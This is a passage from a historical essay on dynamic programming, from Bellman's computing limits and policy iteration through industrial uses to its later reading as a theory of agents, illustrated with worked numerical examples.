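| 3 | 1,000,000 | 1 trillion | 32 years |

Even the 28-hour stage would probably have run into an error on a machine that averaged 15 hours between errors. Using a coarser grid, with 20 values per variable instead of 100, reduces the table for three variables from 1,000,000 entries to 8,000 but gives a rougher answer.

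These problems are intractable, not incomputable, since every table in the list is finite.

### Putting a price on a resource

One remedy was to remove a state variable by replacing a limit with a penalty for using more. Bellman proposed this in 1956, using Lagrange multipliers, a standard calculus method for problems with constraints.

Klein describes a 1957 RAND memorandum in which Bellman said that his equation could determine how many missiles to fire, how many targets to attack and which missiles to send where, but she cites no plan computed with it. If missiles are the only scarce resource, the only state variable is the number left as the planner goes through the targets, but a shortage of fissile material would add a second.

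Suppose a planner has two missiles and 4 kilograms of material for three targets. A light warhead uses 1 kilogram and a heavy one uses 3. No target gets more than one missile.

| Target | Damage, light warhead | Damage, heavy warhead |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 18 |
| B | 9 | 13 |
| C | 5 | 12 |

The planner can replace the limit on material with a penalty for each kilogram used. With no penalty, the planner picks heavy warheads for A and B, which take 6 kilograms and exceed the limit. With a penalty of 3 points of damage per kilogram, a heavy warhead on A is worth 18 − 9 = 9 points and a light one is worth 7. On B, a light warhead is worth 6 and a heavy one 4, and a warhead on C is worth at most 3. The planner now sends a heavy warhead to A and a light one to B, which uses exactly 4 kilograms and does 27 points of damage.

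No other plan within the limits can do better. At this price, the best plan is worth 15 after subtracting the price of its material, so any plan that uses 4 kilograms or less is worth at most 15 + 3 × 4 = 27. With 100 levels of each resource, a solver can replace a table of 10,000 entries with a table of 100, recalculated for each trial price.

The trick can fail when returns rise in jumps. In the first worked example, a manager had three units to share among activities A, B and C, and the best plan gave two to B and one to C. A solver who adjusted the price per unit would never find that plan, because no price leads to a demand of exactly three. If the price is just above 4.5, the manager wants two units, one for A and one for C. If it is just below, he also wants two for B, which makes four.

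### Storing a formula instead of a table

Another remedy keeps all the state variables but stores the value function in a more compact form. Bellman and Dreyfus described it in their 1959 paper as trading computing time, which was expensive, for "additional memory capacity, which does not exist".

They approximated the value function by a polynomial, a sum of powers of the state variables, and kept only its coefficients. In one dimension, each stage goes as follows:

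1. Take a small set of carefully placed values of the state.
2. At each of them, try the permitted decisions and find the best total, using the previous stage's polynomial to value the next state.
3. Turn these totals into the coefficients of a new polynomial.
4. Discard the totals and keep the coefficients.

They used Legendre polynomials, a standard family for which mathematicians had already published the best points and weights.

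The saving grows quickly with the number of variables. The table compares a grid of 100 values per variable with polynomials of two different degrees, where the degree is the highest total power allowed in any term.

| State variables | Grid entries | Coefficients, degree 5 | Coefficients, degree 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 6 | 11 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 21 | 66 |
| 3 | 1,000,000 | 56 | 286 |
| 4 | 100 million | 126 | 1,001 |
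| 5 | 10 billion | 252 | 3,003 |

(The journal prints 55 where the table has 66, apparently by mistake, because the other entries follow a rule that gives 66.) Bellman and Dreyfus concluded that problems with four or five variables, until then "completely untouchable by direct methods", had become feasible.

Their test was more modest, with one state variable, u, which a controller is meant to keep near zero. Without control, u becomes 2u − u² at the next step, so a small disturbance roughly doubles. The controller can add any amount v that keeps u between −1 and 1, and is penalized for both the disturbance and the correction. Negative disturbances are worse than positive ones. A system at 1 stays there without help, but one at −1 would jump to −3, so the controller has to add at least 2.

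They solved a six-stage version twice, with an ordinary grid and with a polynomial based on 14 points.

| Initial u | Lowest cost, grid | Lowest cost, polynomial |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.77 | 1.782 |
| 0.2 | 0.145 | 0.153 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.006 |
| −0.8 | 4.89 | 4.876 |
| −1.0 | 8.67 | 8.666 |

The agreement is good except near zero. At u = 0 the true cost is zero, because nothing needs correcting, and at u = 0.2 the polynomial is more than 5 per cent too high. A good controller keeps the system near zero most of the time, so the largest relative errors fall in the range that would be used most.

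The test shows that the polynomial can replace a grid where a grid already works, but it is weaker evidence for five variables. Fourteen points per variable would make 537,824 points in five dimensions, and at each point the machine would have to search for the best decision, adding up hundreds or thousands of terms for each trial. The polynomial would solve the memory problem, but the computing time would still grow exponentially with the number of variables. The method also depends on a smooth value function. Bellman's 1953 curves were encouraging, since the best return was smooth even where the best split jumped.

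Three years later, the published results had advanced by one dimension. *Polynomial approximation* (Bellman, Kalaba and Kotkin, 1962) gave numerical results for allocation problems with one and two variables, computed with programs in FORTRAN, an early programming language.

### Hand-worked rules and machine-made tables

Bellman and his colleagues found the gold-mining rule of 1951 by algebra, not by having a computer fill in a table, and a planner could apply it with a slide rule. The same is true of the inventory levels they derived in 1954. Massé had printed sample results a decade earlier, but he too worked without a computer.

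Bellman's equations had produced curves by August 1953, about a year after he made the theory public. The evidence for digital computers comes later. In January 1956 Bellman listed applications to scheduling, logistics, control and military problems but gave no results. The polynomial paper reached its journal in October 1957, though it was revised in 1959, and the steel paper followed in May 1958. Regular machine computation therefore probably began between early 1955, when the JOHNNIAC got its larger memory, and 1957. That is three to five years after the theory was first published, a short delay given that RAND had no suitable machine when Bellman began.

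Work by hand and work by machine were less separate than they appear from the dates. The steel problem fitted into a small table because Bellman and Dreyfus had first proved that only a ratio mattered. This supports Klein's argument that the machines' limits shaped the mathematics. *Applied Dynamic Programming* also combines the two, with chapters on allocation, scheduling, trajectories and the computed results of feedback control, and an appendix on the machine itself, Dreyfus's *The RAND Johnniac Computer*.

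## Markov decision processes and the record of use in organisations, 1957 to today

By 1957 computers were solving small dynamic programming problems. Organisations seldom publish how they make decisions, so it is harder to find out whether anyone acted on the solutions. The most likely users were firms that repeatedly faced the same kind of decision, such as when to service a machine. In 1957 Bellman formulated such decisions as Markov decision processes, the form researchers still use.

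### The machine with hidden faults

Bellman (1957), in *A Markovian Decision Process*, started from the problem of replacing industrial equipment, which Dreyfus had studied at RAND. Bellman's machine has several hidden sources of trouble, any of which can spoil an item or stop the machine. The operator can keep producing, inspect one of the sources, or replace parts without looking. The state lists, for each source, the number of items produced since someone last examined it. Bellman took the name from Markov processes, chains of chance events in which the next state depends only on the present one and nobody makes decisions.

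He wanted to know how the best total behaves when the machine runs for a very long time. A two-state machine is enough to show the answer. The figures are invented.

| Condition | Choice | Earnings this week | Chance of good condition next week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Light service | $1,000 | 60% |
| Good | Full service | $800 | 90% |
| Worn | Patch | $400 | 20% |
| Worn | Overhaul | $0 | 90% |

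Let fₙ(i) be the highest expected earnings over n weeks for a machine that starts in condition i. Then

fₙ(i) = the largest value of this week's earnings + the expected value of fₙ₋₁(next condition).

Working back from the last week gives the following totals.

| Weeks left | Best total, good machine | Best total, worn machine | Choice if good | Choice if worn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000 | $400 | Light service | Patch |
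| 2 | $1,760 | $940 | Light service | Overhaul |
| 3 | $2,478 | $1,678 | Full service | Overhaul |
| 4 | $3,198 | $2,398 | Full service | Overhaul |
| 10 | $7,518 | $6,718 | Full service | Overhaul |

With one week left, the operator should choose the option that earns more that week, whether the machine is good or worn. With three or more weeks left, he should pay for full service and overhauls. From then on, each additional week adds $720 regardless of the machine's starting condition, and a good machine is worth $800 more than a worn one.

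Bellman proved that this pattern is general. The best total over n stages stays within a fixed limit of n × r, where r is the long-run growth per stage and is the same for every starting state. His proof assumes that every decision leaves some chance of moving from any state to any other in one step. He noted that weaker conditions would suffice, provided the states form one connected system. If some states could never lead to the others, each group might have its own long-run rate.

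The problem came from industry, but the paper's result is a theorem, and Bellman didn't compute any cases. He avoided dealing with the size of the table by assuming a finite number of states and numbering them. This doesn't remove the curse of dimensionality, because a machine with three sources of trouble, each last inspected up to 100 items ago, already has a million states.

### Howard's policy iteration

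The choices in the table settle after three weeks, but the table alone doesn't rule out later changes. In his doctoral work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Ronald Howard found a method that gives the long-run answer directly. That work led to a 1958 thesis, *Studies in Discrete Dynamic Programming*, and he published a book on the subject in 1960.

Howard's version has four steps.

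1. Choose any policy.
2. Work out what it earns per week in the long run, g, and how much more each state is worth than some reference state.
3. In each state, use those values to find the decision with the highest total of immediate earnings and expected future value.
4. If any decision has changed, go back to step 2 with the new policy. Otherwise stop.

For the two-state machine, a natural first guess is the policy with the highest immediate earnings, light service and patching. Count a worn machine as worth zero and let d be the extra value of a good one. The policy's long-run figures must satisfy

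g + d = 1,000 + 0.6d

g = 400 + 0.2d,

which gives g = $600 and d = $1,000. Now use that $1,000 to compare the choices. In a good machine, light service is worth 1,000 + 600 = 1,600 and full service 800 + 900 = 1,700. In a worn one, a patch is worth 400 + 200 = 600 and an overhaul 0 + 900 = 900. Both decisions change. The new policy earns $720 a week, with d = $800, and a second comparison changes nothing, so the operator has found the best policy.

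This example has only four policies, so he could have tried them all, but a problem with 50 states and two choices in each has more than 10¹⁵. Howard proved that a round of improvement never lowers the long-run rate and that the method cannot stop before it reaches the best rate.

Howard's method matters for the test of executability because it finds the exact best policy for an endless process in a finite number of rounds, whereas Bellman's recursions approach the value of such a process but may never reach it. The number of rounds is finite because a finite problem has a finite number of policies. Each round requires solving as many equations as there are states, however, so the method still could not solve problems with a million states. In his 1961 book, Bellman nevertheless called it the most important method of successive approximation.

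The evidence for a practical origin is circumstantial. Matheson and colleagues (2026) write in *Engineering Good Decisions*, a tribute to Howard, that his official supervisor, Philip Morse, liked mathematical elegance, while George Kimball, who advised him in practice, wanted applied solutions. Howard worked with Kimball on projects at Arthur D. Little, a consulting firm, but the tribute does not connect policy iteration with any particular client.

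In *Research in Semi-Markovian Decision Structures*, Howard (1964) claimed that practical situations had repeatedly required him and his MIT colleagues to generalise the model. One generalisation, which he again illustrated with a machine, lets the time between changes of state vary. Expensive maintenance cuts the running machine's earnings from 6 to 4 per unit of time but makes it run two and a half times as long between breakdowns. An outside repair crew charges more per unit of time than the plant's own but finishes sooner. Choosing the better rate in each state leads to normal maintenance and the plant's own crew, a policy that earns an average of 1 per unit of time. One round of policy iteration switches both choices and doubles the average to 2. The figures are round numbers for teaching and don't come from a real plant's accounts.

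### Costs to suit a desk calculator

The military sponsors of research on planning inside firms at the Carnegie Institute of Technology in Pittsburgh insisted on rules that people could use. The Air Force began funding the work in 1949, and the Navy took over in the early 1950s. The team included the economists Franco Modigliani and John Muth, the engineer and economist Charles Holt, and Herbert Simon, who studied how organisations make decisions. According to Klein's *The Cold War Hot House for Modeling Strategies*, a middle manager had to be able to set up the rule with a few hours' work on a desk calculator, and someone without mathematical training had to be able to update it in five minutes a month.

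The Air Force money ended after Charles E. Wilson, the Secretary of Defense in Bellman's story about the name "dynamic programming", closed the parent programme in 1953. Klein says Wilson was hostile to anything that looked like planning the American economy. That is hard to reconcile with Bellman's claim that he chose a word meaning planning to get his work past Wilson.

The Carnegie team interviewed managers at 15 companies and chose the Pittsburgh Plate Glass Company's paint factory at Springdale. The factory regularly made about 1,500 items, most of which sold seasonally, and supplied 27 warehouses and stores. Each month the manager had to decide how much to produce and how many people to employ. In principle this is a problem for dynamic programming, with stock and the current rate of production as part of the state. But the full calculation needed the probabilities of all possible sales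 in future months, and factories rarely had the records to estimate them.

The team avoided this difficulty by assuming that costs are quadratic, so that missing a target by twice as much costs four times as much. Simon proved that under this assumption the manager can replace uncertain future sales with their expected values and plan as if the forecast were certain. He called this certainty equivalence.

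Assuming a quadratic cost lets a manager choose the best stock from average demand alone, but it treats a gallon short as no worse than a gallon left over. Suppose that in one month customers will want 90 gallons of some paint with probability 0.9 and 190 gallons with probability 0.1, or 100 on average. If the cost is the square of the gap between stock and demand, the best stock is 100 gallons, as it would be for any other set of probabilities with the same average. This is because each further gallon of error adds a cost in proportion to the error so far, and the expected errors above and below balance exactly at average demand. Now suppose instead that each unsold gallon costs $1 and each gallon short costs $20. A stock of 100 gallons has an expected cost of $189, and a stock of 190 has an expected cost of $90. The manager should stock 190, which he cannot work out from the average alone.

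In a 1955 memorandum, Simon, Holt and Modigliani argued that the quadratic form brought a large gain in simplicity for a small loss of accuracy. The team also found that the resulting rule still worked well when the data were inaccurate. A manager who estimated the costs at double or half their true size would pay only 11 per cent more than one who had estimated them correctly.

The rule met the sponsors' requirements. Its constants took three hours to compute on a desk calculator, and the monthly update took five minutes. When the team compared the factory's six-year record with what the rule would have done, they estimated a saving of 8.5 per cent a year. This is better evidence than RAND's steel problem because the costs and sales came from a real plant. But this retrospective calculation doesn't show that the plant's managers ever adopted the rule.

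The part of the project that clearly did spread was the forecasting. The manager still needed an expected value for next month's sales, and after Holt visited the consultant Robert Brown in early 1957 the team used a formula that corrects each forecast by a fraction w of its last error:

new forecast = old forecast + w × (actual sales − old forecast).

If the old forecast was 100 gallons, sales were 120 and w is 0.2, the new forecast is 104. The clerk can throw away the older sales figures. Holt added corrections for trends and seasons, and Klein counts the resulting formula among the most widely used in business forecasting over the following decades. The formula is a by-product of dynamic programming, and firms could use it without optimizing anything.

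Simon and Holt wrote in a memorandum to the Navy that "good theory is theory that works", and that a manager would take little comfort from being told what he could do with perfect forecasts. Simon later developed this idea into his theory of bounded rationality, in which people decide with limited information and limited ability to calculate. Their work on dynamic programming for a client thus led them to argue explicitly against idealized theories of decision making.

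### Surveys of applications

D. J. White, a British operations researcher, spent years looking for applications of Markov decision processes. In *Real Applications of Markov Decision Processes*, White (1985) counted a study if an organisation had implemented its results or if they had influenced a decision. After the first few years, he had found few studies whose results anyone had implemented, although he saw a growing effort to model things as Markov decision processes.

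White (1988), in *Further Real Applications of Markov Decision Processes*, then relaxed the criterion to admit studies that only analysed real data. A researcher can do that with a firm's old records while the firm carries on as before, as the Carnegie team did with six years of a paint firm's records. White (1993), in *A Survey of Applications of Markov Decision Processes*, sorted papers by whether they used real-life data, found general facts about the form of the best policy, or needed special methods of computation. The later surveys therefore include studies whose results may never have been used, so a longer list would not by itself show that more organisations were acting on the results.

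The disappointment extended to agricultural economics. Burt recalled that when he and John Allison published a paper on dynamic programming for farm management, he expected the method to become as routine as linear programming within twenty years. Twenty years later it plainly wasn't routine, even among researchers in his field.

In *Has Dynamic Programming Improved Decision Making?*, the economist John Rust (2019) argues that dynamic programming has revolutionised economics, operations research, engineering and artificial intelligence but has seldom improved the decisions of individuals and firms. He describes several successes, and thinks they are rare mainly because real decisions are often too fuzzy to model well.

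Other writers give very different impressions of how common the method is. *Dynamic Programming: Finite States*, a 2024 textbook, says people use it every day to control aircraft, route shipping and test products. A 2024 article in an INFORMS magazine guarantees that almost none of the people who make daily decisions at an ordinary company would have heard of a dynamic program. The article accepts that the method has real applications, but only to very specialized decisions. Neither claim is a measurement, and they may both be roughly right, because an autopilot can follow a policy that an engineer computed years earlier without the pilot knowing how it was computed.

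### Trucks and locomotives

Some of the clearest evidence of industrial use comes from American freight companies. Much of it comes from Warren Powell, an interested party who worked on the models and started a company, Optimal Dynamics, to sell planning software to the trucking industry. He describes the projects in *Motivating applications* (Powell, 2026).

None of these companies could have filled in Bellman's table. Schneider National, a large trucking firm, had more than 6,000 drivers. Even if the drivers were interchangeable and the country were divided into only 100 regions, there would be more than 10²¹⁸ ways to distribute them. Powell and his colleagues used approximate dynamic programming, which replaces the exact value function with a simple estimate and improves it by simulation. For example, the method can estimate separately for each region how much another driver there is worth.

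Suppose the estimate for Dallas is $300, and in a simulated day an extra driver there adds $400. The program might move the estimate a tenth of the way, to $310. After many simulated days the estimates become steady enough to use. A load that pays $800 and takes the driver to a place where he is worth $310 is then a better choice than one that pays $900 and takes him to a place where he is worth $100. The correction uses the same arithmetic as the Carnegie forecasting formula, with the simulated value replacing last month's sales.

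At the railway company Norfolk Southern, Powell's group worked from 1996 to 2008 on a model for planning locomotive movements. Powell calls it the group's first production system for locomotives based on a formal dynamic program, and says it is still running in 2026. *Strategic tactical and real time planning of locomotives* reports that researchers had applied classical optimization models to locomotives for decades with very few successes, and mentions the many complex rules for how railways should use the locomotives.

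According to *An Approximate Dynamic Programming Algorithm for Large-Scale Fleet Management*, the Schneider model's builders wanted it to match the performance of the company's skilled dispatchers, not to find a better solution. Once the simulated fleet behaved like the real one, managers could use it to study where drivers should live and how a change in work rules would affect the fleet. INFORMS (2010) reported that the work had saved Schneider millions of dollars in the two years since its introduction and had won a prize for operations research in practice. So the company did act on the model's numbers, but these were estimates of what a driver is worth in each place.

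By Aam's dating, Swedish power planners were using Massé's kind of calculation for reservoirs in the late 1950s, less than ten years after Bellman's first paper. For American locomotives, the delay between published theory and use was about forty years or more, so no single figure fits dynamic programming as a whole.

### Too hard to use, or never published?

There are few published reports of organisations using Markov decision processes compared with the number of theorems and textbooks about them. One explanation is that most real problems were too large for the method or too vague to state mathematically. Another is that firms used the method but did not publish their work.

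Firms had reasons to keep quiet about their methods. Carnegie's memoranda to the Navy called the paint factory the Viscous Manufacturing Company to hide its identity. A firm that has found a cheaper way to run its warehouses gains nothing by telling its rivals, and consultants don't usually publish their clients' business. White could therefore survey only the uses he could find. A railway planner may also rely on Norfolk Southern's system every day without knowing what kind of mathematics it contains, and the INFORMS author's imagined tour of ordinary companies would miss that planner.

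However, secrecy did not hide the use of linear programming. Klein reports that two other members of the Carnegie group, Abraham Charnes and William Cooper, started with aviation fuel blending and eventually advised more than a hundred companies and government agencies. Petrochemical firms, which also had rivals and trade secrets, became the standard example of successful users. Something other than secrecy must explain most of the difference between the two methods.

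The published record also favours successes. Prize competitions publicise successes like Schneider's, but a company has little reason to announce that it bought a planning system and abandoned it after a year. The few recorded uses may therefore make the method look more reliable in practice than it was, even if many more went unrecorded.

If modelling was the obstacle, the record of use favours Rust's explanation that people often can't say precisely what the states, probabilities and goals are, rather than the explanation that the models were too large. A table with a million entries was far beyond the JOHNNIAC but is trivial for a modern laptop. Had size been the main problem, use by firms should have become common as computers improved, yet Rust still found little of it in 2019. The comparison with White's results is rough, because Rust and White counted different things.

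The successful cases fit this explanation fairly well. A reservoir has a measurable volume and decades of rainfall records, and a tonne of coal saved has a price. An aircraft's motion follows known equations. The Carnegie team got a usable rule for the paint factory by modelling its costs as simpler than they were, and Schneider's modellers had to reproduce experienced dispatchers' decisions before anyone could rely on the results. A manager deciding whether to enter a new market has no known equations to use and no record of a thousand similar decisions.

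Howard's own career went the same way. According to the tribute, someone at a seminar he gave for General Electric asked whether his teaching could help with a decision about nuclear waste. He said yes, then spent the night wondering how. He went on to found decision analysis, which helps people work out their options, how likely they think each outcome is, and what they want. Most of his later work was in that field.

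## Learning processes, adaptive control and the later reading as a theory of agents

The operator of Bellman's faulty machine knows how likely each repair is to work. He can use dynamic programming to decide how to act on that knowledge, but it does not explain how he could have acquired it. A theory of agents would have to cover both, because it describes decision makers in general, including how they learn about an unfamiliar system. Bellman and his colleagues worked on learning from 1951 on, and this part of their work comes closest to such a theory. Economists and AI researchers later interpreted all of dynamic programming as a theory of agents.

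### Rats and particles

In the summer of 1951, Bellman, Theodore Harris and Hal Shapiro studied a functional equation that came from learning processes. In the recollections Dreyfus excerpted, Bellman says they wrote a long paper about it but never published it. His 1954 bibliography does list a RAND paper by the three men from August 1952, though. It also includes mathematical models of learning by Robert Bush and Frederick Mosteller and by the psychologist William Estes.

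In a simple model of this kind, a rat in a T-shaped maze turns right with probability x. Each turn strengthens the habit, so that a right turn moves x halfway to 1 and a left turn moves it halfway to 0. Let f(x) be the probability that the rat ends up always turning right. Then

f(x) = x × f((1 + x)/2) + (1 − x) × f(x/2).

The solution is f(x) = x. A rat that starts by turning right 70 per cent of the time has a 70 per cent chance of ending up always turning right. The equation becomes much harder to solve if turning one way affects the habit more than turning the other way.

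This looks like dynamic programming but lacks the phrase "the largest value of", because nobody is choosing a policy. The model describes how an animal changes, without specifying what it should do. Bellman devoted one sentence to learning processes at the end of his 1954 address, calling the mathematics very difficult.

According to David Blackwell's review, which MacTutor reproduces, one problem in Bellman's 1953 RAND report involves a choice between treating a particle and looking at it. The particle is in state 0 or state 1. The decision maker wants to get it into state 0 as quickly as possible, but he knows only the probability that it is in state 1. Treating the particle multiplies that probability by a constant smaller than 1, and looking at it reveals its state.

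Suppose the constant is 0.6, the particle starts in state 1, and each treatment or look takes a minute. If the decision maker looks after every treatment, he needs 5 minutes on average to be sure of success. With two treatments before each look, the average falls to 4.7 minutes, and with three it rises to 5.1. Looking doesn't affect the particle, so it is worth a minute only for the information it gives the decision maker.

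### An old machine and a new one

By November 1954 Bellman had also written a paper on the sequential design of experiments, which appeared in 1956. It deals with what he called the two-machine problem, now known as the two-armed bandit, after the slot machine. Someone repeatedly chooses between two machines without knowing how often each succeeds. The problem came from statistics, not from a RAND client. William Thompson had posed it in 1933, and Herbert Robbins posed it again in 1952, apparently without knowing of Thompson's work.

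The problem is easiest to follow when only one success rate is unknown. Suppose a workshop has three parts to make. Its old machine makes a good part 55 per cent of the time. Nobody has tried the new machine, and every success rate from 0 to 100 per cent seems equally likely. Once it has made m good parts and n bad ones, the chance that its next part is good is

p = (m + 1)/(m + n + 2).

This is 1/2 at the start, 2/3 after one good part and 1/3 after one bad part. Let fₖ(m, n) be the highest expected number of good parts with k parts still to make. Then

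fₖ(m, n) = the larger of

- 0.55 + fₖ₋₁(m, n), for the old machine
- p[1 + fₖ₋₁(m + 1, n)] + (1 − p)fₖ₋₁(m, n + 1), for the new machine.

| Parts left | New machine's record | Expected good parts, new machine now | Expected good parts, old machine now | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two good | 0.750 | 0.550 | New |
| 1 | One good | 0.667 | 0.550 | New |
| 1 | Untried | 0.500 | 0.550 | Old |
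| 1 | One good, one bad | 0.500 | 0.550 | Old |
| 1 | One bad | 0.333 | 0.550 | Old |
| 1 | Two bad | 0.250 | 0.550 | Old |
| 2 | One good | 1.350 | 1.217 | New |
| 2 | Untried | 1.108 | 1.100 | New |
| 2 | One bad | 0.883 | 1.100 | Old |
| 3 | Untried | 1.725 | 1.658 | New |

With three parts to make, the manager should start with the new machine, even though the old one is more likely to make a good first part. He should keep using the new machine until it makes a bad part, then switch to the old one. This gives 1.725 good parts on average. A manager who thought only about the next part would always use the old machine and would average 1.65.

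As with the inspector of shells, what the manager knows has to be part of the state.

### Knowledge as part of the state

Bellman and Kalaba (1959), in *Dynamic Programming and Adaptive Processes*, turned this into a general theory. They ranked processes by how much the decision maker knows. At level zero he knows what each decision will do, at level one he knows only the probabilities, and at level two he has to discover the probabilities as he goes along. The state at level two includes both the physical state and an "information pattern", which holds the current estimate of whatever is unknown. The controller starts with an estimate and a rule for revising it, and treats the latest estimate as correct until more evidence arrives.

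Their example is a controller that must keep a quantity u near zero while a random disturbance adds either 1 or 0 to it at every step. If the controller knows how often the disturbance is 1, the state is just u. If not, the state also includes the numbers of ones and zeros so far.

Learning never changes the policy in this theory. The mathematician works out beforehand what to do after every possible record, and the learner only looks up what to do for the record so far. The learner is ideal in the sense that no other policy does better on average from the same starting estimate. It runs an experiment only when the likely benefit to later decisions outweighs the loss from running it. Bellman and Kalaba listed the starting estimate as an assumption, and they described Bayes' rule, their method of revising it, as reasonable but not the only one possible.

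### Why the tables became too large

The workshop's table has ten rows, but with 100 parts to make, the manager would have to distinguish 5,050 possible records of the new machine before the last part. Two new machines beside the old one would give about 4.4 million records, far too many for the computers of the late 1950s, and three would give about 1.6 billion.

The number of possible outcomes matters just as much. In Bellman and Kalaba's control problem, 99 steps can produce 100 pairs of counts. With 100 levels of u, there are 10,000 states, as many as in an ordinary problem with two variables of 100 levels each. But if the disturbance could take ten values instead of two, there would be about 3.9 trillion sets of counts for each level of u.

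Counts are enough only because the controller already knows the general form of the probabilities and is missing one or a few numbers. If he doesn't know the form, his estimate is an entire function, and the value function has to assign a number to every function the estimate could be. Bellman and Kalaba wrote that this effectively ruled out a computed solution. If the problem is well behaved, a programmer could round the estimates to a finite number of possibilities, so such problems are computable in principle but intractable, because the table would be enormous.

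Bellman (1958), in *Dynamic Programming and Stochastic Control Processes*, had already warned that computer memory largely confined the method to first- and second-order systems, and in those problems the controller knew the probabilities. The decision maker most resembled a general learner when its knowledge was part of the state, but adding that knowledge made the curse of dimensionality worse. Bellman and Kalaba reported no numerical results in their 1959 paper and said that computation in this field was by no means routine.

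They still wanted numerical results, and much of the paper explains how to replace an unknown function with a few counts, a step they called essential for computation. According to the publisher's description, Bellman's 1961 book, *Adaptive Control Processes*, aimed to make deterministic, stochastic and adaptive problems "amenable to machine solution". So even this part of the work was not intended as idealized theory, although most of it remained so in practice.

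### What Bellman said about thinking machines

In January 1956, already working on learning, Bellman wrote that decision making was essentially an art and would remain one for some time. Three years later, he and Kalaba argued that a theory of adaptive processes was essential for understanding and developing automata and machines that "learn" (their quotation marks). In the abstract of another paper, *On Adaptive Control Processes*, they called the military and commercial implications of such devices impressive, but considered both their theory and their construction to be in their infancy.

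Bellman used the term "intelligent machines" in the title of a June 1962 RAND memorandum, *Dynamic programming, intelligent machines, and self-organizing systems*. *Dynamic Programming, Learning, and Adaptive Processes*, which dates from 1963 or later, went further and distinguished levels of learning. At the first level, a learner estimates unknown quantities until it knows them. At the next, it recognises that its model of the uncertainty is too simple and adopts a more sophisticated one. The workshop manager is at the first level if he refines his estimate of the new machine's success rate, and at the second if he begins to suspect that the rate falls as the machine wears. Bellman concluded that there are levels of intelligence, and thought the idea important for building automata.

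In the same memorandum he admitted that the numerical methods failed when the state included about ten numbers or any functions. He also wrote that nobody had any idea how the human mind makes decisions when faced with masses of data, conflicting information and imprecise aims. He was therefore proposing a framework for machines that learn, and did not claim that people think this way.

By the early 1970s Bellman was applying the vocabulary to living things. In *Hierarchies of Control Processes and the Evolution of Consciousness*, he identified instinct with a policy, since both give an automatic response to a situation, and equated learning with adaptive control. He thought that animals had evolved special mechanisms for particular tasks, not that they solve functional equations, and that existing mathematics and computers could not yet compete with these mechanisms. In 1978 he published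 an introduction to artificial intelligence subtitled *Can Computers Think?*, which INFORMS's *Brief Biography* mentions.

Bellman himself was therefore among the first to connect dynamic programming with minds. But his explicit statements about intelligent machines begin in 1959, after the main theorems and the first computed solutions, and most of them concern adaptive processes. He later wrote that in 1950 he had been interested in "planning, in decision making, in thinking", though this comes from the same late and unreliable story about how dynamic programming got its name.

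### From what planners should do to what people do

Klein argues that war had shifted the modelling of allocation from describing how markets behave to prescribing what planners should do. Macroeconomists later used the same equations to describe how economic agents behave.

The change began in the Carnegie group that had worked on the paint factory. John Muth, a member of the group, proposed that economists assume people expect whatever the economist's own model predicts, an assumption known as rational expectations. In 1971 Robert Lucas and Edward Prescott applied it to firms that invest without knowing future demand. They showed that if such firms compete and each pursues its own profit, the industry invests exactly as it would under a planner who wanted the greatest total benefit. An economist could then solve the planner's dynamic program and use the answer to describe the market.

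An invented two-year grain market illustrates the logic. This year's harvest is 100 tonnes and next year's will be 60. The price per tonne, in dollars, is 200 minus the number of tonnes sold, and storage is free. A planner would store 20 tonnes, so that people have 80 in each year. Merchants can produce the same result without a planner. If nobody stored any grain, the price would rise from $100 to $140, so merchants who foresee this buy grain now to sell next year. They stop when they have stored 20 tonnes, because the price is then $120 in both years.

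The description holds only if the merchants foresee next year's price. In Lucas and Prescott's problem, they would also have to know the probabilities of future demand, which Bellman and Kalaba's controller has to learn.

In her study of Carnegie, Klein finds it ironic that tools the military had funded for central planning ended up in theories that favored markets over government planning. The new models treated each person as a collection of decision rules. The same research led Herbert Simon to bounded rationality, the opposite view of how people decide.

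The Carnegie team's estimated saving at the paint factory gives some support to Simon, because the managers could have saved nothing if they had already been making the best decisions. One factory can't refute a theory of the whole economy, and economists can reply that people only need to behave roughly as if they had solved the equations. But the military sponsors paid for decision rules presumably because they did not expect managers to find the best ones on their own.

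### From a factory's machine to an agent's environment

Reinforcement learning took longer to adopt dynamic programming. In their textbook's history chapter, Sutton and Barto trace the field to several separate lines of work. One began with the psychology of learning by trial and error. Another, optimal control, included Bellman's value functions and mostly did not involve learning. They credit Chris Watkins's 1989 work, 32 years after Bellman's paper on Markov decision processes, with fully joining dynamic programming to learning from experience. They also say that researchers widely adopted his use of these processes.

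By then the elements of the theory had new names.

| | 1950s planning | Macroeconomics from the 1970s | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A manager or a controller | A household or a firm | An agent |
| What the decisions affect | A plant, a stock or an aircraft | The decision maker's wealth or capital | An environment |
| What counts as success | Return or cost | Satisfaction or profit | Reward |
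| What the best policy is | Advice to a client | A description of behaviour | A target for training |

The new words make the theory sound as if it were about the agent. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, by David Abel, Mark Ho and Anna Harutyunyan, disputes this. It points out that researchers have a standard mathematical model of an environment, the Markov decision process, but no standard model of an agent. It argues that most of the field's work treats the agent as just a means of solving the decision problem.

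The criticism in *Three Dogmas* fits Bellman's 1957 paper well. The states and probabilities in that paper belong to the factory's machine, and the operator has no properties apart from his choices. Bellman and Kalaba's controller is more of an agent, since it has estimates and a way of revising them, but the mathematician supplies both. It could also run out of things to learn, because Bellman and Kalaba assumed that the unknown probabilities stay fixed. *Three Dogmas* also criticises the picture of an agent that searches for a solution and then stops learning, and recommends studying agents that keep adapting.

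The third target is the idea that maximising a single reward can express every goal. This works only for someone who can rank any two outcomes, and people may be unable to rank, say, happiness against justice. Bellman had conceded something similar in his paper on consciousness, writing that in many of the most important control processes "either no criterion function exists or there are too many of them". Kalaba (1959), in *Some aspects of adaptive control processes*, had studied a controller that has only partial information about its objective.

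Dreyfus (2010), in *Neuroscience and operations research*, equates Bellman's optimal policy function with what a particular brain area learns, namely a good action for the current state. Dreyfus had been Bellman's co-author, but he drew on neuroscience that did not exist in the 1950s.

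## Whether practical origins weaken the comparison with AIXI

Bellman and Kalaba's controller could learn how often a disturbance occurs, but its designers had to specify the kind of disturbance in advance. In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed AIXI, an ideal agent without that limit. It can learn about any environment a program could simulate, and it plans with Bellman's recursion, but no computer can run it.

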